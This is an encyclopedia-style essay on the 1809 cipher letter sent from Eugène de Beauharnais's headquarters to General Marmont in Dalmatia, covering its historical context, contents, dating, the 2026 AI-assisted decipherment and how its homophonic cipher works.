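# The 1809 cipher letter to General Marmont, its contents and its historical context

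## The war of 1809, the people involved and the cipher terms

The Marmont letter is a military briefing in cipher from the Napoleonic Wars. In late March 1809 the headquarters of Eugène de Beauharnais, Viceroy of Italy, sent it on Napoleon's orders to General Auguste de Marmont, who commanded the French troops in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. It lists where the French and allied armies stood in the last weeks before Austria went to war with France. The table needed to read it has not survived. The engineer Carter Church published the first full reading, which he made with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* on 18 September 2026.

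The letter was a briefing from the headquarters of Napoleon's stepson, Eugène, as Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) reports, but much of the press called it a letter from Napoleon. The summary at the head of Blick's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, calls it "une lettre codée de Napoléon", although the article itself correctly says that Napoleon ordered it. Yulia Ryabinina (2026), in *ИИ расшифровал послание Наполеона от 1809 года*, names the stepson as the sender but a few paragraphs later says the emperor himself wrote to the general. The wording confirms that Napoleon was not the writer. In the French text printed in Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026), the writer mentions orders that "sa Majesté" had charged him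 to pass on, and Napoleon would hardly have written that about himself.

The other common mistake is Marmont's rank. Linternaute and Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* both call him a marshal. The first line of the letter, in ordinary French, addresses him as "Monsieur le Général Marmont". He became a marshal only in July 1809, after the battle of Wagram.

### Why Austria chose war

*Voor een nieuw Oostenrijk* (Van Hattem, 2011), a Leiden dissertation on the Austrian army reforms, describes the consequences of Austria's heavy defeat at Austerlitz in 1805. In the Treaty of Pressburg, signed on 26 December that year, Austria gave up Venetia, the Tyrol and other lands, promised France reparations and accepted the effective end of the Holy Roman Empire. The treaty also gave Dalmatia to the Kingdom of Italy, a French client state in the north of the peninsula with Napoleon as its king,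 which is why a French general was on the Dalmatian coast.

Austria's resentment turned into a plan for war after Napoleon deposed the Spanish Bourbons in the spring of 1808 and gave their kingdom to his brother Joseph. According to Church, the Austrian government concluded that the Habsburgs would be next unless they attacked while Napoleon's best troops were busy in Spain. History of War's *Franco-Austrian War of 1809 (War of the Fifth Coalition)* describes that fear as widespread but mistaken, and counts the war among the few that Napoleon did not start.

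In July 1808 an entire French corps surrendered at Bailén in southern Spain, and a month later the British beat another French force at Vimeiro in Portugal. These defeats showed that French armies could lose. They also led Napoleon to withdraw 108,000 soldiers from Germany in October, more than half his strength there, to reinforce Spain. The war party at the Austrian court, led by the minister Johann Philipp Stadion, thought there might never be a better time to go to war.

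Austria had other motives for war besides Spain. Peter Hicks, in *The Battle of Aspern/Essling*, written for the Fondation Napoléon, cites a wish for revenge for 1805, rising Austrian nationalism, and bitterness over Austria's exclusion from Italy and Germany. *Habsburg Policy and the Austrian War of 1809* (2008) emphasizes factions inside the imperial family. Emperor Francis had come to support war by December 1808, and the formal decision followed at a meeting on 8 February 1809. Lack of money hastened the move to war, since the treasury could keep the army on home soil only until late spring.

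Archduke Charles, the emperor's younger brother, was at that meeting. He had rebuilt the army and was going to command it, but he did not want the war. According to History of War, the peace party had centred on him. On 8 February he questioned Austria's chances, then accepted his brother's decision and prepared for the campaign.

His doubts look reasonable, because the plan depended on what others would do. The Austrians expected that Prussia would probably join in, that Germans under French domination would rise, and that Russia would stay out. Prussia declined. Russia had given assurances to both sides. At Erfurt in the autumn of 1808 Tsar Alexander agreed to support France if Austria attacked, and early in 1809 he let Stadion know that his troops would move slowly and avoid hostilities. So in March 1809 Napoleon could formally count the Russians as allies, but the Austrians had private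 reasons not to worry much about them.

### The forces on each side

Church credits Charles with 340,000 regulars and a new militia, the Landwehr, with a paper strength of 240,000, for a total of 580,000. Enrico Acerbi's *The Austrian Imperial-Royal Army (Kaiserliche-Königliche Heer) 1805 – 1809* puts the whole Austrian force of 1809 at about 630,000, so Church's figures are roughly right and, if anything, a little low. Warfare History Network gives 230,000 for the militia alone, although it wrongly describes the Landwehr as Hungarian.

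However, the Landwehr's 240,000 men were a strength on paper. According to Hicks, the force began with 150 battalions under edicts of May and June 1808. That would mean 1,600 men per battalion, more than twice the average of about 700 in the French battalions in Dalmatia. The Austrians may have intended their militia battalions to be that big, but it is hard to believe that many were. The men had second-rate weapons and little training, and the government had intended them for home defence.

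Charles also could not send all the regulars against one target. The plan called for one army for Italy, another to threaten the Duchy of Warsaw (Napoleon's Polish client state), and the main army, about 185,000 men, for Germany. In mid-March, as Napoleon was ordering the briefing for Marmont, the Austrians changed their plan for the main attack. History of War dates the new orders to 12 and 13 March. The Austrians moved most of the army from Bohemia, north of the Danube, to the Bavarian border south of the river, and lost about a month in doing so.

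Since 1805, Charles had given the Austrian army permanent corps (large formations able to march and fight on their own), more light infantry and better artillery. Van Hattem thinks that in practice the reforms mostly changed how Austria recruited its soldiers. The generals were 63 years old on average, and Charles could not dismiss them. Historians have long disagreed about how much the army improved. According to van Hattem, David Chandler's standard history of Napoleon's campaigns attributed France's harder-won victories after 1808 to the falling quality of French recruits. Robert Epstein, who wrote a study of Eugène's part in the war, thought instead that the Austrians had got better. Both explanations can be true, and the French army of early 1809 lends some support to Chandler's.

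That army was largely new. Napoleon left Spain in January 1809, reached Paris on the 23rd and began to assemble troops in Germany, where his forces had been about as weak as Vienna hoped. World History Encyclopedia's *War of the Fifth Coalition* puts the new force at 230,000, most of them raw French recruits or soldiers from the allied German states. During March it was still spread across southern and central Germany. Marshal Davout was to gather his troops around Bamberg, the Saxons were to assemble at Dresden, and Masséna and Oudinot were to advance to Ulm and Augsburg. Napoleon had to cover a long line because he did not know where the Austrians would strike. He also thought he had more time than he did. According to History of War, he assumed in his instructions of 30 March that nothing would happen before the middle of April. According to World History Encyclopedia, he thought he was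 safe until May.

### Eugène and Marmont

Eugène de Beauharnais (1781–1824) was Napoleon's stepson, the son of Joséphine by her first marriage. He governed the Kingdom of Italy as Napoleon's viceroy, and in 1809, aged 27, he commanded its combined French and Italian army in the north-east of the country. Most historians have had a low opinion of him as a general, though van Hattem notes that Epstein came to rate him more highly. In March 1809 he mainly relayed orders. Napoleon sent them from Paris to Milan, and Eugène passed on those that concerned Dalmatia, because Marmont was nominally under his command.

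Auguste de Marmont was 34 and a personal friend of the emperor. He had served under him in Italy in 1796 and then in Egypt, and had been in Dalmatia since the summer of 1806. In *Mémoires du maréchal Marmont, duc de Raguse*, he writes that when he arrived, a dishonest supply officer in Venice was shipping spoiled grain, the bread stank, and more than a quarter of the army was in hospital. Marmont replaced the single large hospital at Zara (now Zadar) with many small ones close to the troops. He got grain by sea from Apulia, in southern Italy, and cattle from Ottoman Bosnia. A year later, he writes, the army had grown by more than 5,000 men but never had over 500 in hospital at once, even in the worst of the summer heat. Marmont is describing his own success, so he may have exaggerated it.

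By 1809 Marmont had a good corps. Its soldiers had trained with the Grande Armée at the camp of Boulogne and then missed the bloody campaigns of 1806 and 1807 in Prussia and Poland, so the veterans were still alive. Napoleon considered it his finest. Church gives its strength as about 13,000 men by Napoleon's count, and others make it 14,000. It had two infantry divisions and 78 guns, a lot for a force that size.

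### Why Marmont was cut off

The Adriatic is a long, narrow sea running from north-west to south-east, with Italy on its western shore. Eugène's army stood at the northern end, around Venice and on the plain of Friuli. Dalmatia is a strip of the eastern shore, today mostly in Croatia, with Zara towards its northern end and Ragusa (Dubrovnik) far down the coast.

To march from Dalmatia to Friuli, Marmont had to go north along the coast and around the head of the Adriatic. Nearly all the land on the way was Austrian. Austrian Croatia began just beyond the river Zrmanja, not far from Zara. Next came Carniola, the country around Laibach (Ljubljana), and then the port of Trieste, about 200 kilometres from Zara in a straight line and much farther on foot through the mountains. The French held part of Istria, the peninsula south of Trieste, but Austrian land separated it from Dalmatia. Ottoman Bosnia,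 to the east, was friendly enough to sell cattle but offered no useful route. The only other way was by sea, where British warships were active.

This was an inconvenience in peacetime, but once war broke out, Austrian troops would stand between Marmont and every other French army, and he would have to fight his way out or wait behind fortress walls until another army relieved him. Napoleon wanted the letter in cipher because it gave the position of nearly every army he could use against Austria, and any officer carrying it from Eugène had to cross Austrian territory or water that the British patrolled.

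### The cipher terms

The **plaintext** is the readable message, and the **ciphertext** is the same message written in signs. The **key** is the table that shows which sign stands for which letter or word, and sender and receiver each need a copy. In a **substitution** cipher, the writer replaces each letter with a sign and keeps their order.

Take the word ELBE, the German river, with a key invented for the purpose:

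| Type of key | Entries needed | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Simple substitution | E = 14, L = 31, B = 70 | 14 31 70 14 |
| Homophonic substitution | E = 14, 52 or 83; L = 31; B = 70 | 14 31 70 52 |
| Key with a word-sign | ELBE = 96 | 96 |

The simple version is weak because both E's become 14, so anyone who intercepts the message can tell that the word begins and ends with the same letter. The weakness is worse over a whole page, because E is the most common letter in French and its sign will be the most common sign.

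**Homophones** are different signs for the same letter, like 14, 52 and 83 in the second row. The writer chooses freely among them, which hides the letter's repetition. The receiver doesn't have to guess, since each sign still has only one meaning. A cipher that uses homophones is called a homophonic cipher. Common letters get several signs and rare ones may need only one, which evens out the frequencies of the signs.

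A **word-sign** stands for a whole word, as 96 does in the last row. It saves time and hides the word's length. The Marmont letter's cipher uses both devices. Church found several signs for each common letter, and single signs for words such as *vous* and *général*.

To **decipher** a message, in the strict sense, is to turn it back into plaintext using the key, which for Marmont's staff meant looking up signs in a table. To **break** a cipher is to work out the key without being given it.

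## What the letter says

The Marmont letter begins with one line in ordinary French. The writer tells Marmont that he should have received "mes lettres des 8, 14 et 20 courant", his letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the current month. The remaining 24 rows are in cipher.

The line begins "Vous avez dû recevoir" ("you should have received"). Couriers to Dalmatia could be intercepted, so the writer could not be sure that any of the three letters had arrived. The dates let Marmont check whether one was missing. An enemy who captured the letter would have learned from this line only who it was for and that three others had gone out, six days apart.

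The sentence continues in cipher. In the French text that Linternaute prints, the three letters contained "les ordres et instructions" (the orders and instructions) from the emperor. This letter is instead meant to inform Marmont of the position of the French and allied armies, which the writer introduces in the next sentence with "Je m'empresse aujourd'hui" (I hasten today). "Je m'empresse" was a common courtesy in French letters and does not mean that the news was urgent.

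### The list of armies

Irina Sebeleva (2026) published a Russian translation of the list in *«Не бойтесь этого сброда»*. Most of the commanders appear under their titles. Marmont would have known them all, but a modern reader needs the names.

| Name in the letter | Who he was | Troops | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke of Danzig | Marshal François Joseph Lefebvre | Bavarians | 40,000 |
| Prince Poniatowski | Józef Poniatowski, war minister of the Duchy of Warsaw | Poles | 30,000 |
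| Prince of Ponte Corvo | Marshal Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte | Saxons | no figure |
| Duke of Auerstedt | Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout | French | 80,000 |
| Duke of Rivoli | Marshal André Masséna | nationality not stated | 60,000 |
| General Oudinot | Nicolas Charles Oudinot | an elite corps | 40,000 |

The list starts in Bavaria, where Lefebvre held Munich and Passau. Passau is on the Austrian border, where the Inn flows into the Danube, and Munich is nearly 150 kilometres to the south-west. Lefebvre came from Alsace and had been a sergeant in the royal army before the Revolution. He earned his title by besieging Danzig and taking it from the Prussians in 1807.

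The list then moves from Bavaria to Poland. Poniatowski's army was camped on the Vistula and threatening Kraków, which Austria had held since the last partition of Poland in 1795. Poniatowski was a nephew of the last Polish king, but he was born in Vienna and had begun his career as an Austrian officer.

The remaining positions run back westwards along Austria's northern border. Bernadotte had the Saxon army in front of Dresden, facing Bohemia. His title came from a tiny principality in southern Italy that Napoleon had given him. He is better known as the man the Swedes chose in 1810 as heir to their throne, and his descendants still reign in Sweden.

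Davout was at Bayreuth, west of Bohemia, with the largest force in the list. At Auerstedt in 1806 he had beaten the main Prussian army with far fewer men. Masséna's troops were at Ulm and Donauwörth, on the Danube well behind the Bavarians. His title came from Rivoli, where Napoleon won one of his early victories over the Austrians in 1797. Oudinot was the only French commander in the table who was not yet a marshal. He and Marmont became marshals that July.

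This order was not Eugène's idea. Linternaute notes that the surviving correspondence between him and Napoleon lists the same armies in the same order, with similar figures.

All the army strengths are in round tens of thousands, so they are approximate. The text may also change in places. Church calls it a "full working reading" and devotes a section of his write-up to its "soft spots".

Marmont could learn from the list that Austria had enemies in many other places and could not send its whole army against him. Little of it could have helped him plan a march, because Kraków is more than 700 kilometres from Zara and he had no way of working with Poniatowski or Bernadotte. Details of the Austrian troops just across his own border would have been more useful to him.

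### Why Austria was "heading for ruin"

The writer then reassures Marmont that the Russians are marching against Austria ("Les Russes marchent contre l'Autriche"). In the English version that Euronews published, he puts the army of Friuli, Eugène's own force, at 80,000 men. He says that if Marmont adds the Dalmatian corps, without even counting the reserves forming everywhere in the rear, he will see that Austria is about to be attacked on every side at once. He concludes that Austria "court à sa perte", a French idiom for rushing towards one's own ruin.

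Euronews prints "the army [of] Friuli", and the brackets suggest that the translator supplied a word missing from the French. Church found one word, CONSEQUENT, in ordinary letters in the fourteenth row of the cipher. It may come from the sentence about Austria's ruin, which has "consequently" in the English version.

"Every side" is only a slight exaggeration, since the only gap was the Ottoman frontier in the south-east. The Bavarians were to the west of Austria, Davout to the north-west, the Saxons to the north and the Poles to the north-east. The Russians would come from the east, Eugène from the south-west and Marmont from the south.

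The French position looks stronger on the map than in troop numbers. The five strengths in the table add up to 250,000 men, and the army of Friuli brings the total to 330,000, slightly fewer than Archduke Charles's 340,000 regulars. Marmont's own corps and the Saxons would have put the French side ahead, but not by enough to make Austria's ruin certain. The argument for certain ruin therefore depends on simultaneous attacks, the uncounted reserves and the Russians. The Russians were the weakest part of that argument, given the tsar's private assurances to Vienna.

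The writer leaves Austria's strength out of this argument and assumes that France and its allies will attack. That makes the passage a poor assessment of the coming war, but it was probably not meant as one. Linternaute describes the letter as an attempt to reassure an isolated commander, and this passage fits that description better than any other.

### The instruction about the "rabble"

The letter then instructs Marmont that, when the order to march arrives, he must not let himself be overawed by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" (a few troops or a gathering of rabble). The French verb is "en imposer", to impress or intimidate. The sentence has "ne" without the usual "pas", but it makes sense only as a prohibition, and the English translation treats it as one. "Canailles" is a term of contempt, and a sharp change of tone from the letter's polite opening.

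The sentence does not identify the rabble. The writer may have meant armed peasants in the mountains or the Austrian border troops and militia in Croatia, who would be the first opponents Marmont met on his way north.

The contempt in the deciphered letter's phrase "gathering of rabble" may have been Napoleon's own. Svetlana Tsygankova (2026) writes in *Секретное письмо Наполеона из 1809-го взломала нейросеть* that the text of his order printed in 1865 has a similar passage, which tells Marmont not to let "a handful…" hold him up and then breaks off. Tsygankova takes "gathering of rabble" to be the missing ending, but it could equally be Eugène's paraphrase, since "a handful" and "a gathering" are different words.

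The order to march was still to come, since "Alors que vous recevrez ordre de marcher" is in the future tense. The sentence gives no date, route or destination, and only tells Marmont how to behave once that order arrives. Any instructions for the time before that would have been in the letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th. The letter therefore did not set him moving, though Sebeleva could give that impression by writing that Marmont, having received this information, joined Napoleon's main forces and distinguished himself at Wagram.

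## Napoleon's order of 16 March 1809 and the date of the letter

On 16 March 1809 Napoleon wrote from Paris to Eugène in Milan and told him to let Marmont know where every French and allied army stood. Church quotes his instruction to send this information "dans une lettre chiffrée et par un officier intelligent" (in a ciphered letter and by an intelligent officer).

Euronews has "a reliable officer" instead, which is a weaker demand. Besides guarding the letter, as a reliable officer would, an intelligent one could change his route, judge when to destroy the paper and answer Marmont's questions.

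Marmont already had his own instructions from Napoleon, a long set sent from Valladolid, in Spain, which Eugène had passed on to him on 27 January. If the Austrians massed troops between Dalmatia and the river Isonzo, in north-east Italy, Marmont was to leave small garrisons in the southern ports, take more than 16,000 men to the border and try to join the army of Italy from there. If he lost, he was to fall back on a fortified camp at Zara, where Napoleon thought he could hold out for a year.

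Marmont knew much less about the other armies. On 14 March Eugène told him that Napoleon had finished his preparations in Germany and that the French armies would be facing the enemy everywhere by the 20th. Eugène named no corps or commanders and gave no numbers. The order that Napoleon wrote two days later supplied those details.

### The order and the letter compared

DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), which has the fullest comparison in the press, reports that the armies in the Marmont letter match those in Napoleon's order almost item by item, in both sequence and strength. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the list jumps oddly from Bavaria to Poland and back. Someone listing the same armies from scratch would more likely have followed the Austrian border in one direction, or begun with Davout, who had the most men. Eugène's staff must have worked from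 Napoleon's order or a copy of it.

"Almost" allows for some differences, but DeepTech does not say what they are, and Linternaute only calls the figures similar. Small changes would not be surprising, since troops were arriving in Germany throughout March and Eugène may have had newer numbers than Napoleon did on the 16th. Today, such changes would be indistinguishable from a misread sign or an error by the clerk who enciphered the letter.

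DeepTech is right that the letter is not a word-for-word copy of the order. Eugène's headquarters certainly added the opening sentence, since Napoleon could not have written on 16 March about a letter that Eugène sent on the 20th. The remarks about the cipher and the officer were meant for Eugène, so there was no reason to repeat them to Marmont.

The phrase "gathering of rabble" cannot be compared with the order, because the order as printed in 1865 stops after "a handful". The printed text comes from the *Correspondance de Napoléon Ier*, the official edition that Napoleon III commissioned. Its editors may have removed an insult, since they left out other passages that they thought would harm Napoleon's reputation, or they may have been unable to read the word. Albert du Casse's edition of Eugène's papers, published a few years earlier, is the obvious place to look for the missing word.

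### Why the letter cannot be from 1807

The line in ordinary French gives three days but no month or year. Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq, who published the photograph of the letter in 1969, dated it to 1807. So did Satoshi Tomokiyo, a researcher in Tokyo whose website Cryptiana lists unsolved historical ciphers. According to DeepTech, Tomokiyo has since checked Church's solution and changed the date to 1809.

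Euronews reports that Church used the letter's troop numbers, officers' titles and unit positions to redate it. The titles rule out 1807, because Masséna became Duke of Rivoli and Davout Duke of Auerstedt only in 1808. They also show that the letter was written before Oudinot became a marshal in July 1809, because he is still a general in the list.

The politics of 1807 do not fit the letter either. France was at war with Russia until that July, so no Russian army could have been marching against Austria on Napoleon's side. The Duchy of Warsaw, whose troops Poniatowski commanded, did not exist until the peace treaty of the same month. Austria had stayed out of the war, and Napoleon had no reason to surround it with more than 300,000 men.

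The form of address may explain the mistake. Napoleon had made Marmont Duke of Ragusa in 1808, and by October of that year the minister of war was writing to him as "Monsieur le duc". A letter to plain "Monsieur le Général Marmont" therefore looks older than 1808. But Eugène still wrote "monsieur le général Marmont" on 14 March and 18 April 1809, and added "duc de Raguse" only in May.

The link between this cipher and 1809 predates Church's work. He started from a partial key by Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, which the French cipher association ARCSI hosts on its website. The heading of ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont* already has the right year and sender. "Grammont" is almost certainly a mistake for Marmont, because Tant's values work on the Marmont letter. The correct year was therefore online while Cryptiana still had the wrong one.

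### Eugène's letters of 8, 14 and 20 March

The titles and the politics come from the deciphered text, so a date based on them depends on Church's reading. But the line in ordinary French is enough to date the letter without any key. Eugène wrote to Marmont from Milan on 8, 14 and 20 March 1809, and all three letters are printed in Marmont's correspondence.

| Date | What Eugène told Marmont |
|---|---|
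| 8 March | Scout the Croatian border and find a position from which to tie down an Austrian force a third larger than your own. If you stay inactive at Zara, you will be of no use to the army of Italy. |
| 14 March | Move to the border and mark out a fortified camp. Napoleon is ready but does not intend to attack. |
| 20 March | Take up a position on the border at once and keep the road to Zara open. War is close, and you should expect an order to invade. |

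These are exactly the days in the first line. A coincidence is very unlikely, since there are 4,495 ways to pick three days from a month of 31, and Marmont spent less than three years in Dalmatia. The match also confirms that Eugène sent the letter, because the writer calls the three letters "mes lettres" and they are Eugène's.

Marmont's correspondence has been in print since the 1850s, and the first line of the letter has been available since Vilcoq published it in 1969. A historian who compared the two could have corrected the date decades before anyone broke the cipher.

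The contents fit too. The deciphered opening refers to the three letters as carrying orders that "sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner" (His Majesty has charged me to give you). Eugène had used the same verb on 8 and 14 March when he passed on Napoleon's wishes. On the 14th he also introduced his news with "Aujourd'hui, je m'empresse de vous prévenir", very close to the "Je m'empresse aujourd'hui" of the ciphered letter.

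The similarity in style is weaker evidence than the dates. The phrases were stock ones, and Marmont's memoirs could have biased the reading towards the language of his circle, because they were among the texts GPT-6 Astra used to judge what good French looked like. DeepTech reports that Church reran the solver without the memoirs and other texts of the period, and that it recovered the same main content.

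Eugène's claims about Russia also became progressively more confident. In January he told Marmont that Russia would "probably" make common cause with France. By 14 March he was saying that Russia was "franchement avec nous", openly on the French side, and that the Austrians were discovering too late that they had been wrong to count on it. In the ciphered letter he says the Russians are already marching.

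The letter of 20 March also helps explain the "rabble". In it Eugène reported that troops in Croatia were on the move and that there was said to be a "rassemblement", or gathering, at Bihać and at Novi on the river Una, near the Austrian border with Ottoman Bosnia. He may have had this report in mind when he told Marmont in the ciphered letter not to fear a "rassemblement de canailles". Napoleon probably did not have it in mind when he wrote of a "handful", since he was writing in Paris four days before Eugène's letter.

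On the 20th Eugène had also told Marmont that the order to invade would not apply if the Austrians opposite him had a larger corps than his own. A cautious general could have used that exception as a reason to stay where he was. The warning in the ciphered letter made this harder, because a few troops or a crowd of armed peasants would no longer count as an excuse.

### Narrowing the date to late March

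The writer calls the 20th a day of the current month ("courant"), so he was writing between 20 and 31 March. The end of that range is secure even without this word, because Eugène told Marmont on 10 April that fighting had begun, and the order to march had not yet come when the ciphered letter was written.

Courier travel times make the last third of March even more likely. Napoleon's instructions of 14 January from Valladolid were on their way from Milan to Marmont on the 27th, 13 days later. In a straight line, Paris is about half as far from Milan as Valladolid is. At the same pace, an order of 16 March would have arrived around the 23rd, and probably sooner, because the January courier had to cross Spain in winter during a war. Eugène's letter of 20 March contains nothing about the positions of the armies in Germany and Poland. The simplest explanation is that Napoleon's order had not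 reached him yet.

If so, Eugène's staff wrote the letter after the order arrived, probably between 21 and 31 March. Church dates it to about two weeks before the Austrian invasion, or around 26 March. That is a good estimate, but the published evidence does not establish the exact day.

The positions of the units are of limited use in dating the letter. The list has Davout at Bayreuth, whereas Napoleon's first bulletin of the war put him at Regensburg when the Austrians crossed into Bavaria, so the list describes an earlier stage. But Eugène took it from an order of 16 March, and he would have sent Marmont much the same positions whether he wrote on the 21st or the 31st.

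### Is this the letter Napoleon ordered?

Church writes that the surviving document is "that letter, or one written to exactly that order". According to DeepTech, it is very probably the letter itself.

The opening line supports DeepTech. Eugène lists his earlier letters of the month, and none of the three contains the positions of the armies. If he had sent Marmont a briefing on them after the 20th, he would surely have listed it. A second, revised briefing is therefore unlikely, unless he sent both on the same day.

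However, there may have been several copies of the letter, all with the same contents. Eugène's instructions of 27 January carry the note "par duplicata" ("in duplicate"), the usual precaution when a courier might not get through. He had even more reason to send duplicates in late March. The letter in the photograph could be the one that Napoleon's "intelligent officer" carried, a duplicate that went by another route, or a copy that stayed in Milan.

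It is unclear whether Marmont ever read the cipher letter. DeepTech assumes that he received it, but the match with Napoleon's order shows only that Eugène's headquarters wrote it. Marmont's published correspondence does not settle the question. It goes straight from Eugène's letter of 20 March to one of 18 April and has no readable version of the cipher letter. The letter of 10 April is also missing, so the gap does not prove that the cipher letter failed to arrive.

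## How the letter's cipher works

The Marmont letter opens with a line of ordinary French, followed by 24 rows of two-digit numbers, single letters and invented symbols. Church counts 1,300 signs in those rows, counting repeats, or about 54 per row. He finds 155 different signs, so each occurs about eight times on average.

The cipher probably mixes numbers with letters and symbols for a practical reason. It needed 155 signs, and there are only 100 two-digit numbers, from 00 to 99. Three-digit numbers could have filled the gap, but a clerk who mixed them with two-digit ones would have had to mark where each number ended. Because letters and symbols make up the rest, the digits can always be read in pairs.

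Of the 155 signs, 29 stand for whole words and two for a doubled S. That leaves at most 124 for single letters, or about five for each letter of the alphabet. SecurityLab's *Историки ждали больше двух веков* (2026) adds that some signs meant nothing and served only to confuse codebreakers. Other ciphers did use such fillers, but neither DeepTech nor La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026) mentions any in this one, and Tant's table has no entry for them, so the claim needs better support.

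### What Tant's table contains

Daniel Tant's partial key, which ARCSI hosts under the name "Grammont", consists of a list of letters and a list of words. Most letters have a two-digit number, and many also have a second, non-numeric sign.

| Entries | Contents |
|---|---|
| Number and a second sign | C 47, D 81, F 68, G 27, I 96, J 26, L 59, M 12, N 31, O 42, P 55, S 76, SS 48, T 65, Z 83 |
| Number only | A 22, E 35, H 73, K 33, Q 64, R 79, U 82, V 15, Y 17 |
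| Symbol only | B |
| Blank letters | W, X |
| Blank words | Titles: général, Maréchal, sa Majesté. Articles and forms of *de*: le, la, les, de, des, du. Prepositions: à, au, dans, par, en, pour. Pronouns and the like: je, vous, il, ils, ce, leur. Others: que, et, es, ne, n, pas, point, virgule |

Church counts 33 letter values in this table. The copy on ARCSI's website appears to have 38, or 40 with the two signs for SS. The reason for the difference is unclear.

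Tant's table is incomplete. It has no X, which French uses in common words such as *deux* and *aux*. It also gives only one number each for A, E, R and U, which are among the most common letters in French, whereas Church found several signs for every common letter. Many of the missing signs must therefore stand for common letters.

The list of words has 29 entries, the same number as the word-signs Church found, and it includes all five words he gives as examples (*de*, *que*, *les*, *vous* and *général*). The two lists may well be identical, although a word could have had more than one sign. Tant knew which words had their own signs but not what the signs were. *Virgule* means "comma", so the clerk could encipher punctuation too. *Point* could be a full stop or part of a negative.

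The numbers do not follow alphabetical order. If they had risen steadily from A to Z, anyone who identified a few letters could have roughly guessed the numbers for the others. But a receiver, who starts from the number, has to search the whole table for it. Cryptiana's *An Original French Naval Code (1778)* (2025) describes a French code of 1778 for the governor of Saint-Domingue that avoided this problem with two tables, one in alphabetical order for writing and one in numerical order for reading. Marmont's staff may also have had a second list, but with only 155 signs they could have managed without one.

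### Enciphering a word

Suppose that Eugène's clerk wants to write PONT, the French for "bridge" and the beginning of Bernadotte's title, Prince of Ponte Corvo. With the numbers in Tant's table, P is 55, O is 42, N is 31 and T is 65:

**PONT = 55 42 31 65**

Each of these four letters has a second sign, so the clerk can write the word in 16 ways, and Marmont's staff could read any of them as PONT. However, in ARCSI's copy of the table, the second sign for P appears to be the same as one of the signs for SS, so the staff might have had to tell from the context which was meant.

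The cipher has a single sign for SS, 48, which hides the double letter and shortens the message by one sign each time. PASSAU, the town on the Inn that Lefebvre's Bavarians were holding, could be enciphered letter by letter as 55 22 76 76 22 82. The repeated 76 would be a clue for a codebreaker, since French doubles only some of its letters. With the sign for SS, the clerk writes 55 22 48 22 82 instead. SS occurs often in the letter, including in *empresse*, *connaissance*, *Russes*, *laisser* and *rassemblement* in the passages that Linternaute prints.

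Both A's in PASSAU become 22 here, because Tant's table has only that number for A. In the letter itself, the clerk could have used a different sign for the second A.

Place names took the most work because the known word list has none. La Presse de Tunisie reports that the letter also puts Austrian troops at Laibach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg, so it did tell Marmont something about the enemy near his border. The clerk had to spell out all four names. KLAGENFURT has ten different letters and needs ten signs: 33 59 22 27 35 31 68 82 79 65.

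### How several signs hide a common letter

E makes up about 15% of the letters in ordinary French. A single sign for E would occur about 195 times in a message of 1,300 letters, nearly twice as often as any other sign.

If E has five signs and the clerk uses them equally, each makes up 3% of the message and occurs 39 times. That is about as often as M or P would occur with a single sign, so a codebreaker can no longer tell which signs mean E by counting.

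Giving extra signs only to E would not be enough. S and A each make up about 8% of French text, so their signs would become the most common and an enemy could start with those. All the frequent letters need several signs, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. To even out the counts completely, a designer with 124 signs would have to give E about 19 and the rarest letters one each. Tant's table has two signs for J, though J is so rare that it hardly needed a second.

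The clerk used some signs more often than others. The 33 signs whose values Church took from Tant account for 435 of the 1,300 units, or about 13 uses each, while the other 122 average seven. Some unevenness is unavoidable because rare letters have signs too, but it gave an enemy more clues than equal use would have.

The letter's shortness helped to protect it, because an enemy would have had little evidence about each of the many signs in so few rows. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that five signs remain ambiguous because they appear only once.

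### What stays visible

Giving a letter several signs (homophones) does not change the order of the letters, so Church's claim that "counting frequencies gets you nowhere" is true only of counting single signs. In French, U nearly always follows Q, so the sign after the one for Q probably means U. The designer reduced this clue by giving *que* its own sign, but it remains in words like *quelques*, which occurs in the warning about the rabble.

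Repeated words can also show through. The letter gives six troop strengths, all in thousands. The clerk could hardly leave them as figures, since a plain 40 would look like a cipher sign, and no number words appear in Tant's list. The clerk therefore probably spelled out *mille* ("thousand") six times. How well homophones hide this depends on how freely the clerk uses them:

| Signs used for each letter | Ways to write *mille* | Chance that at least two of the six look identical |
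|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 32 | about 39% |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 0.5% |

These figures assume that the clerk chose signs at random. A clerk in a hurry would tend to reuse the signs he had memorized, so the real chance would be higher. *Mille* also has a doubled L, for which Tant's table has no special sign.

Even when whole words never repeat exactly, parts of them do. Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar (2023) based a decipherment method on this repetition. They reduced ciphertexts to their patterns of recurring signs and trained a language model on homophonic ciphers with random keys to predict the plaintext. Such a method ignores the shapes of the signs, so invented symbols give no more protection against it than numbers do.

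The word-signs partly undo the protection that the homophones provide. *De* is one of the most common words in French, so if it has only one sign, that sign will recur often, whereas spelling the word out as D and E could vary the signs. Several signs for *de* would have been safer but would have made the table longer.

### Using the cipher at headquarters

Word-signs saved the clerk considerable work. The opening sentence continues in cipher with "renfermant les ordres et instructions que sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner", which has 65 letters. Tant's list includes *les*, *et*, *que*, *sa Majesté*, *de* and *vous*, and with one sign for each, the clerk could write the passage in 48 signs, about a quarter fewer.

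If the clerk needed five seconds to find and write each sign, the whole letter, at 1,300 signs, would still have taken nearly two hours. A larger table could have shortened the work considerably. Another French table that ARCSI hosts has single numbers for *Grande-Bretagne* and for *troupe* with its endings. Tant's list has no *armée*, *corps* or *Autriche*, which is odd for a cipher between two army headquarters on the eve of a war with Austria.

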